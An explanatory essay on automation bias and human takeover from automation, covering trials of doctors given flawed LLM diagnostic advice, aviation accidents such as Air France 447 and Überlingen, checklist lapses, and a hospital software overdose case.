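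*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged, while for the others the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

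Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the difference on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points.

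The researchers introduced the errors themselves, so the trial meas ​ures how doctors respond to bad advice, not how often a current model gives it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot separate any harm from being misled from the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that does separate the two. Correct AI advice helped greatly, and wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI.

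Experience partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The very experienced did best, at 82.3% and 45.5%.

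Similarly, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study of rare blood diseases, reports that a model's list of possible diagnoses improved the results of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased output removed much of the gain. The doctors who benefit most from the advice are therefore also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

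Error rates of 30% or 50% are far higher than most hospitals would accept in a working product. Doctors in these trials saw a wrong answer every few cases, which may have made them more suspicious than they would be in practice. If complacency works as it did in the 1993 experiment, doctors will probably check a tool less when it rarely errs, and be more likely to miss the errors it does make.

The best evidence on a low error rate is more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. The researchers found that a pathologist had done harm by adopting the AI's error in only 12 readings, one for every ten errors. The AI also multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis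 by about 2.5. In some of the 120 readings, the sample may have been so hard that the pathologist would have been wrong without help, so adopting the AI's error did no extra harm. The one-in-ten figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed. Still, the trial shows that a useful aid can cause very little harm of this kind when its errors are rare and the people checking it look at the samples themselves.

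Evidence from ordinary practice is thinner. In a 2026 trial of a chatbot that helped with referrals to specialists, researchers tested whether doctors were copying its assessments into their notes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could hardly distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. This counts against wholesale copying, but it does not show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

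This research has covered omission errors less than commission errors. One exception is *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), which tested an AI that withheld its doubtful predictions from clinicians. This reduced the overall harm from automation bias, but the clinicians missed more of the patients who had the condition. They may have been reassured when the AI gave no prediction, much as Skitka's students were when they received no prompt.

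Telling doctors when to be careful has some effect. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Explaining the AI's reasoning seems less useful than a warning. *AI Consilium*, a 2026 paper on second opinions from language models, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

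If doctors rejected a model's errors and kept its correct answers, a doctor with a model would do better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews the trials that allow this comparison. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who worked with AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone. They did make better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own.

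## Taking control back from automation

Once an operator notices that automation has failed, someone has to fly the aircraft or run the plant without it. Bainbridge argued that automation makes this difficult because it often leaves people the hardest tasks and takes over the easy ones that used to give them practice.

Bainbridge gave the example of an operator changing a setting in a process plant. An experienced operator can move the output smoothly to its new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. A once-skilled operator who has spent years watching the automation may have become inexperienced again, especially in judging how much to adjust and when. If the output swings after this operator takes over, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last adjustment was clumsy. Something has usually gone wrong by the time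 an operator takes over, so the job calls for someone more skilled and less busy than usual.

Knowledge fades too, because people find it harder to recall what they rarely use. Operators taking over also need time to learn the current state of the plant. Those who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a sudden failure leaves no time for this. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

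Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, so a person or a machine must keep controlling it. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

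### Which skills fade

Casner and colleagues tested part of this argument in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next on the route, and recognising a failed instrument.

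So the pilots' thinking had suffered more than their handling of the aircraft, though Bainbridge had expected both to decline. But the pilots had probably flown by hand a great deal early in their careers, so the result may not hold for people who have used automation from the start.

An operator can also lose track of a task within a single session, before any skill has time to fade. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions for a car journey. A computer gave them one of five levels of help, from none to full automation, and then failed. People who had worked with full automation took longer to make their next decisions than people who had worked by hand. They knew the basic facts about as well as the manual group but understood less well what those facts meant. The intermediate levels, which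 kept people involved in the decision, did less harm.

### Air France 447: a sudden handover

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds became inconsistent, and the autopilot and autothrust disconnected.

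The flight controls also switched from *normal law*, in which the computers prevent a stall, to *alternate law*, in which that protection is lost. Engineers had designed this switch for events such as several probes icing over. The rule is sensible because a computer that keeps trying to protect the aircraft using false data can endanger it.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot and then the autothrust disconnect; the pilot flying announces that he has control and pulls the nose up |
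| 02:10:16 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 02:10:36 | The left speed display is correct again and shows 223 knots, about 50 less than before |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously; the pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling |
| About 02:11:06 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots; the aircraft is near its highest point, 38,000 feet |
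| About 02:11:42 | The captain returns; the speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea; everyone on board dies |

The airspeed readings were lost only briefly, with the left display wrong for 29 seconds, but the climb did much more damage. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, which an airliner at that height can do only by losing speed. It had been flying at about 240 metres per second. If it gained 3,000 feet, or 914 metres, purely by exchanging speed for height, its speed would fall to √(240² − 2 × 9.81 × 914) ≈ 199 metres per second. Drag slowed it further, and the engines were initially producing less thrust than level flight required.

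The BEA found the pilot's first pull on the controls easier to explain than the later ones. The autopilot's disconnection had startled him, the aircraft was rolling, and faulty readings made it look as if the aircraft had lost about 300 feet. He may have kept pulling because the roll absorbed his attention, because he had wanted to climb out of the cloud, or because he feared flying too fast. A message on the central display gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The other co-pilot told him several times to descend but could not easily see how he was moving his sidestick, the small control lever beside his seat.

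Both co-pilots recognised that the speed readings were wrong, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. No message identified the problem. They had practised the procedure in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the long series of messages that appeared on this flight.

Neither pilot mentioned the stall warning, although it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. For most of the preceding 46 seconds, another alarm had filled the cockpit with noise. The flight director bars had disappeared and come back in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The pilot flying may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall, which is true under the flight controls' normal law. All this is inferred from recordings, and the BEA presents much of it only as possible.

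The rule for the stall warning later made matters worse. The computers reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured airspeed is very low, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the right action, the speeds became valid again and the warning restarted. This can't explain why the crew ignored the warning for its first 54 seconds, but the BEA thought that the stops and starts had confused the captain.

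Crews on earlier flights that lost their speed readings had behaved similarly in some respects. Almost all those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, and none used the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. The designers were therefore wrong about how more than one crew would respond. The accident is weaker evidence that automation erodes skills. The BEA found that the pilots had lacked practical training in flying by hand at high altitude, so they had never properly acquired that skill.

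### Startle, surprise and takeover time

Annemarie Landman and colleagues distinguish two reactions that accident reports often combine. *Startle* is a fast bodily response to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. *Surprise* occurs when events don't match a person's expectations. Startle soon passes, but surprise lasts until the person finds an explanation that fits the events, which is harder under stress.

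*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017) describes an experiment in which 20 airline pilots practised recovering from a stall in a moving simulator. Each pilot then faced one expected and one unexpected stall. More of them had trouble following parts of the recovery procedure when the stall was unexpected. Since they had all just practised, lack of skill can't easily explain the difference. Pilots in a simulator still know that something may go wrong, so surprise could have a larger effect on a quiet night flight.

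*Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take control back from automated cars. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds. Drivers were slower when they had a device in their hands or were looking at another task, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment.

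A car at 130 km/h travels 98 metres in 2.7 seconds. A designer also has to allow for drivers much slower than average. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. At 130 km/h, the slowest would have covered more than 900 metres. Some may have taken their time, so this range is a poor guide to emergencies.

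Most of these figures measure when a driver first steers, brakes or switches the automation off, which is a poor guide to how well they then drive. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. The pilot flying on Air France 447 took control almost at once, and his first inputs began the climb that led to the stall.

Cars have the advantage that they can usually stop. Under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. This is an example of Bainbridge's automatic shutdown, although a car that stops in a traffic lane creates a new hazard.

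### Automation that hides a growing problem

A handover can also be sudden because the automation has been compensating for a fault that nobody noticed. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting its effects until they are too large to control.

Suppose one engine of an airliner slowly loses thrust and the autopilot turns the control wheel to keep the wings level. If the autopilot can turn the wheel by up to 25 degrees, the wings stay level until the fault requires more correction than that, and then the aircraft starts to roll. A pilot can see the problem growing before the roll by watching the wheel, but gets no warning from watching only the wings.

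#### Air Transat 236

On 24 August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Toronto to Lisbon with 306 people on board. Mechanics had recently replaced its right engine and fitted parts that did not match, so a hydraulic line rubbed against a fuel pipe until the pipe broke. *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), by the Portuguese investigation agency GPIAA, reconstructs how much fuel was in each tank.

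| Time | Left wing | Tail | Right wing | Difference between wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 04:38, the leak starts | 10,100 kg | 3,500 kg | 10,100 kg | 0 |
| 05:11, the last transfer from the tail starts | 8,750 kg | 3,135 kg | 6,750 kg | 2,000 kg |
| 05:31, the transfer ends | 8,000 kg | 0 | 5,000 kg | 3,000 kg |
| 05:36, the crew connects the wings | 7,750 kg | 0 | 3,650 kg | 4,100 kg |

The aircraft carried some fuel in its tail, which an automatic system pumped forward during the flight. This time the system pumped it into the right wing, and it flowed from there to the leak. Without that fuel, the difference in fuel between the wings would have grown by about 212 kg a minute and reached 3,000 kg at about 05:16. It actually reached 3,000 kg at 05:31, two minutes before an advisory message about the imbalance appeared. This agrees with the GPIAA's finding that the transfer delayed the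 advisory by about 15 minutes.

The crew had other signs of the leak, including the falling fuel total and a transfer message that stayed on for 19 minutes. But they were busy with odd oil readings in the right engine, which the leak had also caused, and the investigators thought it very unlikely that they would have noticed.

After the advisory appeared, the pilots treated it as an ordinary fuel imbalance. Working from memory, they opened a valve that let the left wing feed the right engine, which sent the left wing's fuel to the leak. The engines stopped at 06:13 and 06:26. The captain glided the plane for 19 minutes to an airfield in the Azores, and everyone survived.

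The hidden transfer was only part of the problem. When the crew opened the valve, the left wing still held 7,750 kg of fuel. The investigators concluded that following the leak procedure would have saved enough fuel to land with the left engine running, and they called the crew's failure to follow it the key factor. An earlier advisory might not have helped if the crew had responded to it in the same way.

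Airbus later offered a more informative alert. It compares the fuel loaded at the start with the fuel still on board plus the fuel the engines have used, and warns the crew if more than 3,500 kg is missing. Given the quantities above, it would have gone off at about 05:17. Moving fuel between tanks cannot hide a leak in this comparison because it does not change the total. The GPIAA also recommended that automatic transfer systems detect and prevent abnormal transfers, and alert the crew to them.

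#### Aeroflot-Nord 821

On the Boeing 737 that crashed at Perm, Russia, in September 2008, two automatic systems, one of them the autothrottle, compensated for the same fault. The right engine produced more thrust than the left when the two thrust levers were side by side, and the autothrottle could even this out by setting the levers at different positions. The Interstate Aviation Committee's *Final Report* found that the fault had existed for over a month and had repeatedly caused the autothrottle to disconnect. The day before the crash, the airline had listed the autothrottle as out of service, although it worked. Crews kept using it, and nobody had corrected the engines.

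During the approach the autothrottle disconnected again, as designed, because the difference in thrust was too large. The pilots noticed and began moving the levers together by hand, which left the thrust uneven. The autopilot held the wings level by turning the control wheel to the right. When the co-pilot added power at low speed, the wheel reached the autopilot's limit of about 25 degrees, and the aircraft began to roll left at two degrees a second. He acted 13 seconds later, when the aircraft had banked 32 degrees.

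The co-pilot levelled the wings about half a minute after that, so the hidden compensation did not lead directly to the crash. In doing so he disconnected the autopilot, probably by accident, and neither pilot mentioned it. He flew by hand for over a minute and a half, with the thrust still uneven, before asking the captain to take over. The captain said he could not do it either and rolled the aircraft the wrong way, increasing the left bank from 30 degrees to 76. The aircraft crashed 30 seconds after the co-pilot's request, killing all 88 people on board.

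AeroSafety World (2010) gives the official primary cause as spatial disorientation, meaning the crew lost track of which way the aircraft was tilted. The Interstate Aviation Committee also reported poor training, fatigue and alcohol in the captain's body. Neither pilot had learned the basic skills for handling uneven thrust from widely spaced engines, but the investigators found that most other pilots of this aircraft had handled it the same way. Automation had allowed the airline to operate without these skills, but it can't have worn them away in these two pilots, who had never learned them.

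### When the pilot and the autopilot act against each other

A takeover can also fail because the automation is still engaged. The clearest cases come from the Airbus A300 and A310, on which pushing the control column did not disconnect the autopilot in landing mode or in go-around mode, which is used to break off a landing and climb away. The rule prevented an accidental knock from disconnecting the autopilot close to the ground.

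On these aircraft the column moves the elevator, while the autopilot can also move the whole horizontal stabiliser, which is larger and more powerful. If a pilot pushes the nose down during an automatic go-around, the two can end up working against each other:

1. The pilot pushes the column, and the elevator lowers the nose.
2. The aircraft drops below the climb that the autopilot is trying to fly.
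3. The autopilot moves the stabiliser to raise the nose.
4. The pilot feels the nose rise and pushes harder.

The aircraft may fly almost normally while this goes on, because the two forces roughly cancel, but the stabiliser keeps moving towards its limit. If the pilot stops pushing or the autopilot disconnects, the stabiliser stays where it is and the nose rises sharply. Extra thrust from engines mounted under the wings pushes the nose up further.

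On 11 February 1991, an A310 of the East German airline Interflug was climbing on autopilot after abandoning a landing at Moscow when its pilot pushed the control column forward to counter the climb. According to the FAA's 1996 review of crews and their automation, the push did not disconnect the autopilot, which moved the stabiliser almost fully nose-up. The autopilot then changed to a mode in which force on the column did disconnect it. The nose rose to 88 degrees, nearly vertical, and the speed fell below 30 knots. The aircraft stalled several times before the crew regained control.

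The crew of China Airlines Flight 140 had much less height. On 26 April 1994 the first officer was flying an A300 by hand towards Nagoya, Japan, when he accidentally triggered the go-around mode at about 1,000 feet. The captain told him to cancel it, but the mode stayed active. The crew then switched on the autopilot, and the first officer kept pushing the control column forward to stay on the approach. According to Japan's accident investigators, the autopilot moved the stabiliser from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up in response. The crew disconnected the autopilot, but the stabiliser stayed there. An automatic protection against stalling then added thrust, which raised the nose further. The captain took over and tried to climb away, but the nose rose past 50 degrees and the aircraft stalled. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

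The rule was sound for an automatic landing, in which a knock on the column could be disastrous. But it was faulty for a go-around by 1994 at the latest, because the Moscow incident had shown what could happen when a pilot pushed the column. Airbus had already designed a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot applied more than about 15 kg of force to the column above 400 feet in go-around mode. It recommended the modification to airlines in June 1993, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. The French authorities made it compulsory after the crash.

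Disconnecting the autopilot would not have returned the stabiliser to its normal position. The modification works because it ends the conflict before the stabiliser has moved far. It also keeps the original protection near the ground, where an accidental disconnection is most dangerous.

Two people can act against each other in the same way. On Air France 447, the co-pilot in the left seat took control without announcing it, and the pilot flying took it back almost immediately, also without saying so. Near the end of the flight, both moved their sidesticks at once.

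### Who should have the final authority

The pilot at Nagoya needed a simple way to override the automation, while at Perm automation that overrode the captain might have prevented the last roll. Manufacturers differ on whether pilots should be able to exceed the limits set by the flight controls. In normal law, Airbus's sidestick aircraft have *hard limits*, which the pilot can't exceed with any amount of force on the sidestick. They include a bank of 67 degrees, a load of 2.5 times the force of gravity and an angle of attack just short of a stall. Boeing's 777 has *soft limits*, which make the controls heavier as the aircraft approaches them but let the pilot exceed them by applying more force.

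The main argument for human authority is that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and a hard limit imposes their assumptions on a pilot who may know better. The limit also depends on sensors, which can feed the computers false data, as happened on Qantas 72. In his guidelines for NASA, Billings added that pilots who are responsible for the safety of a flight must be able to command it.

China Airlines Flight 006 is a common example. In 1985 this Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The captain recovered with a pull of about 5 g, twice the load an Airbus would allow, and the damaged aircraft landed safely. But the autopilot had been compensating for the failed engine until it could no longer hold the wings level. A hard limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive.

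Supporters of hard limits stress speed and precision. A pilot about to hit a hillside needs as much lift as the wings can give, and with a hard limit can pull the stick fully back without fear of a stall. Hard limits helped the Airbus A320 that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled its engines. The NTSB found that they let the captain pull fully back without risking a stall, and all 155 people survived. It also found that the same software weakened his final attempt to raise the nose, so the aircraft may have hit the water harder than necessary.

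Air France 447 is evidence both for and against automated limits. In normal law, the aircraft would have resisted the stall. But that protection disappeared along with the airspeed readings it depended on, and the pilot flying may have kept relying on it.

The dispute turns on how often three things happen:

- *a* is the number of accidents in which a hard limit acts on false data and the pilot cannot overrule it.
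- *b* is the number in which a pilot wrongly goes past a limit that would have saved the aircraft.
- *c* is the number of emergencies in which a pilot saves the aircraft only by going past the limit.

Hard limits prevent more crashes than they cause if *b* is greater than *a* + *c*. Soft limits reduce *a* and *c*, but they let a confused pilot like the captain at Perm override them. All three numbers are small, and safe recoveries are studied less than crashes, so we can't tell from a few famous accidents whether *b* is larger than *a* + *c*.

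The answer can also differ by function. The US Air Force fitted F-16 fighters with a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. In 2016 it saved a trainee who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona and could not take control. The system activates only at the last moment when a pull-up will still work, so it rarely interferes with a pilot who is in control, and a conscious pilot can override it.

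## When people carry out written procedures

Pilots who take over from automation usually have a written procedure to follow, and so do nurses, mechanics and air traffic controllers. A sound procedure can still lead to harm if someone skips a step, if the situation no longer matches the one it was written for, or if another valid instruction contradicts it.

### Forgotten steps

In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-82 crashed just after take-off because its crew had not extended the flaps. The taxi checklist included this step, but they did not use it. A Spanair MD-82 crashed at Madrid in 2008 after its crew also had not extended the flaps. On both aircraft, the warning for wrong take-off settings failed to sound.

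Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, count 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators blamed mainly on the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a task essential to the flight and did not catch the omission with the checklist. Inexperience does not explain such lapses. Dismukes (2007) describes five accidents in which highly experienced pilots forgot a simple step they had carried out thousands of times.

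Psychologists distinguish *retrospective memory*, which is recalling something learned, from *prospective memory*, which is remembering to do something at the right moment. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003), in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, read 1,299 incident reports that airline staff had sent to a confidential US database in 2001. They found 75 memory failures by pilots, and 74 of these were failures of prospective memory.

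| Main reason for forgetting | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The usual cue was missing | 27 | The crew never changed to the tower's radio frequency and landed without clearance |
| The crew stopped watching for the right moment | 19 | The co-pilot was looking for a switch as the aircraft climbed past its cleared altitude |
| Habit took over | 14 | The crew accepted a new route, then flew the one they used three or four times a week |
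| The intention was vague | 14 | After a change of runway, the crew left the old runway's heading selected |

In 13 reports the crew landed without clearance, nearly always because they had forgotten to contact the tower. Normally the approach controller tells a crew to change frequency and they do it at once, so the instruction is also the reminder. In several reports, the controller had told them to change later, at a certain point on the approach. By then the crew were busy and nothing reminded them. Most noticed only after landing, when they reached for the radio to call ground control.

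Interruptions work in a similar way. In a practised routine, each step cues the next, so a pilot who breaks off to answer a question loses the cue and has to remember to come back. For this reason, an article from the Flight Safety Foundation calls any checklist with two or more items a trap.

Voluntary reports can't show how often crews leave out steps, so Ben Berman, an airline pilot, watched from the cockpit's spare seat on 60 ordinary flights. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports that he recorded 899 departures from procedure, about 15 per flight, including trivial ones. A flight involves so many steps that crews probably departed from procedure in well under 1% of the opportunities. Berman was the only observer, so nobody could check how consistently he recorded the departures.

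The 194 departures from procedure that involved checklists help explain why checklists can miss a forgotten step. At these airlines, pilots first set the controls from memory in a fixed order, then use the checklist to confirm the most important ones. In 48 cases, a pilot instead set the controls while reading the list, so there was no second check. In another 43, a pilot answered without looking, answered before looking, or said that a control was correctly set when it wasn't. A pilot who has seen a switch in the right position on thousands of flights may look at it and see what they expect. This may have happened on a Helios Airways Boeing 737 in 2005. Its pressurisation switch was in the wrong position after maintenance, and the crew missed it in their preparations and on two checklists. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died.

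Setting the controls and then checking them gives less protection than it seems to, because a hurried crew is likely to do both badly. Suppose one flight in ten is hurried. On hurried flights, the crew forgets the flaps once in 100 flights, and the checklist fails to catch the mistake once in 10 times. On calm flights, the crew forgets once in 10,000 flights, and the checklist fails once in 100 times. Multiplying the average rates would predict about 2 take-offs without flaps per 100,000 flights, but the true figure is about 10, nearly all on hurried flights.

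The other pilot is a further safeguard, but crews corrected only 18% of the departures Berman recorded. Monitoring captains corrected 28% of the flying pilot's departures, while monitoring first officers corrected 12%. First officers may notice less or be reluctant to challenge a captain.

Automation seems to make some steps easier to skip. Pilots must call out when they are 1,000 feet from their target altitude, and a chime sounds at about the same moment. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews missed this call, or made it only after the chime, about a third of the time. The autopilot still levelled the aircraft correctly. The call matters only if someone has set the wrong altitude, and in that case the chime may not sound.

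### Procedures that no longer fit

A crew can also remember every step of a procedure that no longer suits the situation. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes a double bind. When harm follows, others blame people for being inflexible if they kept to the procedure despite signs that it did not fit, or for breaking the rules if they departed from it without knowing the whole situation.

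Dekker's example is Swissair Flight 111, an MD-11 that left New York for Geneva on 2 September 1998. The pilots noticed a strange smell and then smoke, and turned towards Halifax, Canada. The co-pilot, who was flying, wanted to descend quickly and proposed dumping fuel early to make the aircraft lighter for landing. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on going through the smoke checklists, and put off deciding about the fuel. The fire spread until the pilots lost control, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 229 people on board.

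Dekker counts this as a case in which people had to choose between following the procedure and surviving. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which published its final report two months after the journal accepted Dekker's paper, calculated that from any point after the first smell, an approach and landing at Halifax would have taken longer than the fire allowed. The co-pilot's plan would therefore not have saved the aircraft, and the accident is not evidence that adapting works better. It still illustrates the dilemma, because neither pilot could know how much time they had.

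The pilots at first took the smell for an air conditioning problem. That was a reasonable guess, but that alone didn't justify working through the checklist before hurrying to land. Suppose that rushing to land when there is no serious fire does 1 unit of harm on average, and delaying when there is one does 100. The first harm isn't zero because a fast approach in a heavy aircraft carries some risk. If *p* is the probability of a serious fire, rushing is better when 100*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is more than about 1%, so a crew can be right to land at once even if they think a serious fire is very unlikely.

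The Board found that the checklist could take 20 to 30 minutes to complete. As a better rule, it recommended that crews who meet smoke from an unknown source prepare to land without delay. The old checklist was faulty even for its intended cases, because those included hidden fires.

Dekker objects to the usual demand for stricter compliance after such accidents. People under more pressure to comply will wait for stronger evidence before they depart from a procedure, and collecting it takes time they may not have. They will depart from procedures wrongly less often, but will more often follow one when they should have adapted it. A stricter condition for raising an aircraft's spoilers involves the same trade-off. Better judgement would reduce both errors, so Dekker wants organisations to train people in when and how to adapt procedures, but concedes that nobody has established how to do this.

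### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying a party of schoolchildren and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were approaching the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. Both had TCAS, a collision avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units coordinate to order one crew to climb and the other to descend.

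A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He noticed the conflict late and gave the Tupolev an order of his own.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending on a TCAS order, but the controller does not take this in |
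| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board die |

The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS, and both descended. Either order alone would have prevented the collision. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. Without TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

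The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, and was told that the controller was sending them down. Their manual partly supported following the controller, since it described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. The German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS, and the national rules and manuals that drew on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory.

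The controller was also covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Technicians had taken the main telephone system and a visual conflict warning out of service for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own screens but could not reach him by telephone.

In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets the rules for air traffic, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS order at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

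TCAS has priority because it updates its data on the other aircraft about once a second and coordinates the two manoeuvres, which a controller speaking to one crew at a time cannot do as quickly. But the rule for controllers depends on hearing the pilot's report, which the controller at Überlingen missed.

The conflict was also foreseeable. In January 2001 a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 had followed a controller's order to descend although its TCAS had ordered it to climb, while the other aircraft descended as its own TCAS ordered. They narrowly missed each other, and the 747's final evasive dive injured about 100 people on board. The orders to descend and to climb were each sound, but by 2002 the rules were at fault for not making clear which took priority.

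### A 39-fold overdose

In 2013 a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital gave a 16-year-old boy about 39 tablets of the antibiotic Septra instead of one. The boy, called Pablo Garcia in published accounts, had a rare genetic disease and was in hospital for a routine colonoscopy. Robert Wachter, who then led hospital medicine at UCSF, reconstructed the events in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

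The boy weighed 38.6 kg, and hospital policy required doctors to order drugs by weight for children under 40 kg. The doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which the computer converted to 193 mg. The available tablet contained 160 mg, about 17% less. Another policy required pharmacists to ask the doctor to rewrite an order if rounding would change the dose by more than 5%, so the pharmacist asked the doctor to order 160 mg.

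The doctor reopened the order and typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the unit on the screen was still milligrams per kilogram. Salber reports in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* that the hospital had set up the software to keep the unit from the previous entry. The computer multiplied 160 by the boy's weight, 38.6 kg, to get 6,176 mg, or 38.6 tablets, which it rounded to 38½. The correct total was 160 mg, so the order was for 38½ times the correct dose.

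| Safeguard | What it was for | What happened to this order |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing by weight | Preventing adult doses for small children | The computer multiplied the correct total by 38.6 |
| Rewriting the order | Keeping pharmacists from changing a child's dose by themselves | The doctor had to enter the dose again, and the mistake got in |
| Overdose alerts | Warning of doses outside the usual range | An alert appeared, and the doctor and then the pharmacist dismissed it |
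| Dispensing robot | Packing exactly what the order specifies | It packed 38½ tablets |
| Barcode scan | Confirming that the drug and dose match the order | The dose matched |

The robot and the barcode scan could not catch this mistake, because both compared the tablets with the order and the order was wrong. They are good at catching other errors, such as a nurse picking up another patient's drug. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) observes that everyone involved carried out the order exactly as recorded.

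The alerts did compare the dose with a normal one. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government agency, reports that colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts". The advice was bad but understandable. Monitors in one hospital's intensive care units produced 187 warnings per patient per day. Most warnings about drug orders have no clinical importance, and doctors override the vast majority of them. As with any alarm for a rare fault, ignoring these warnings is usually right but occasionally disastrous.

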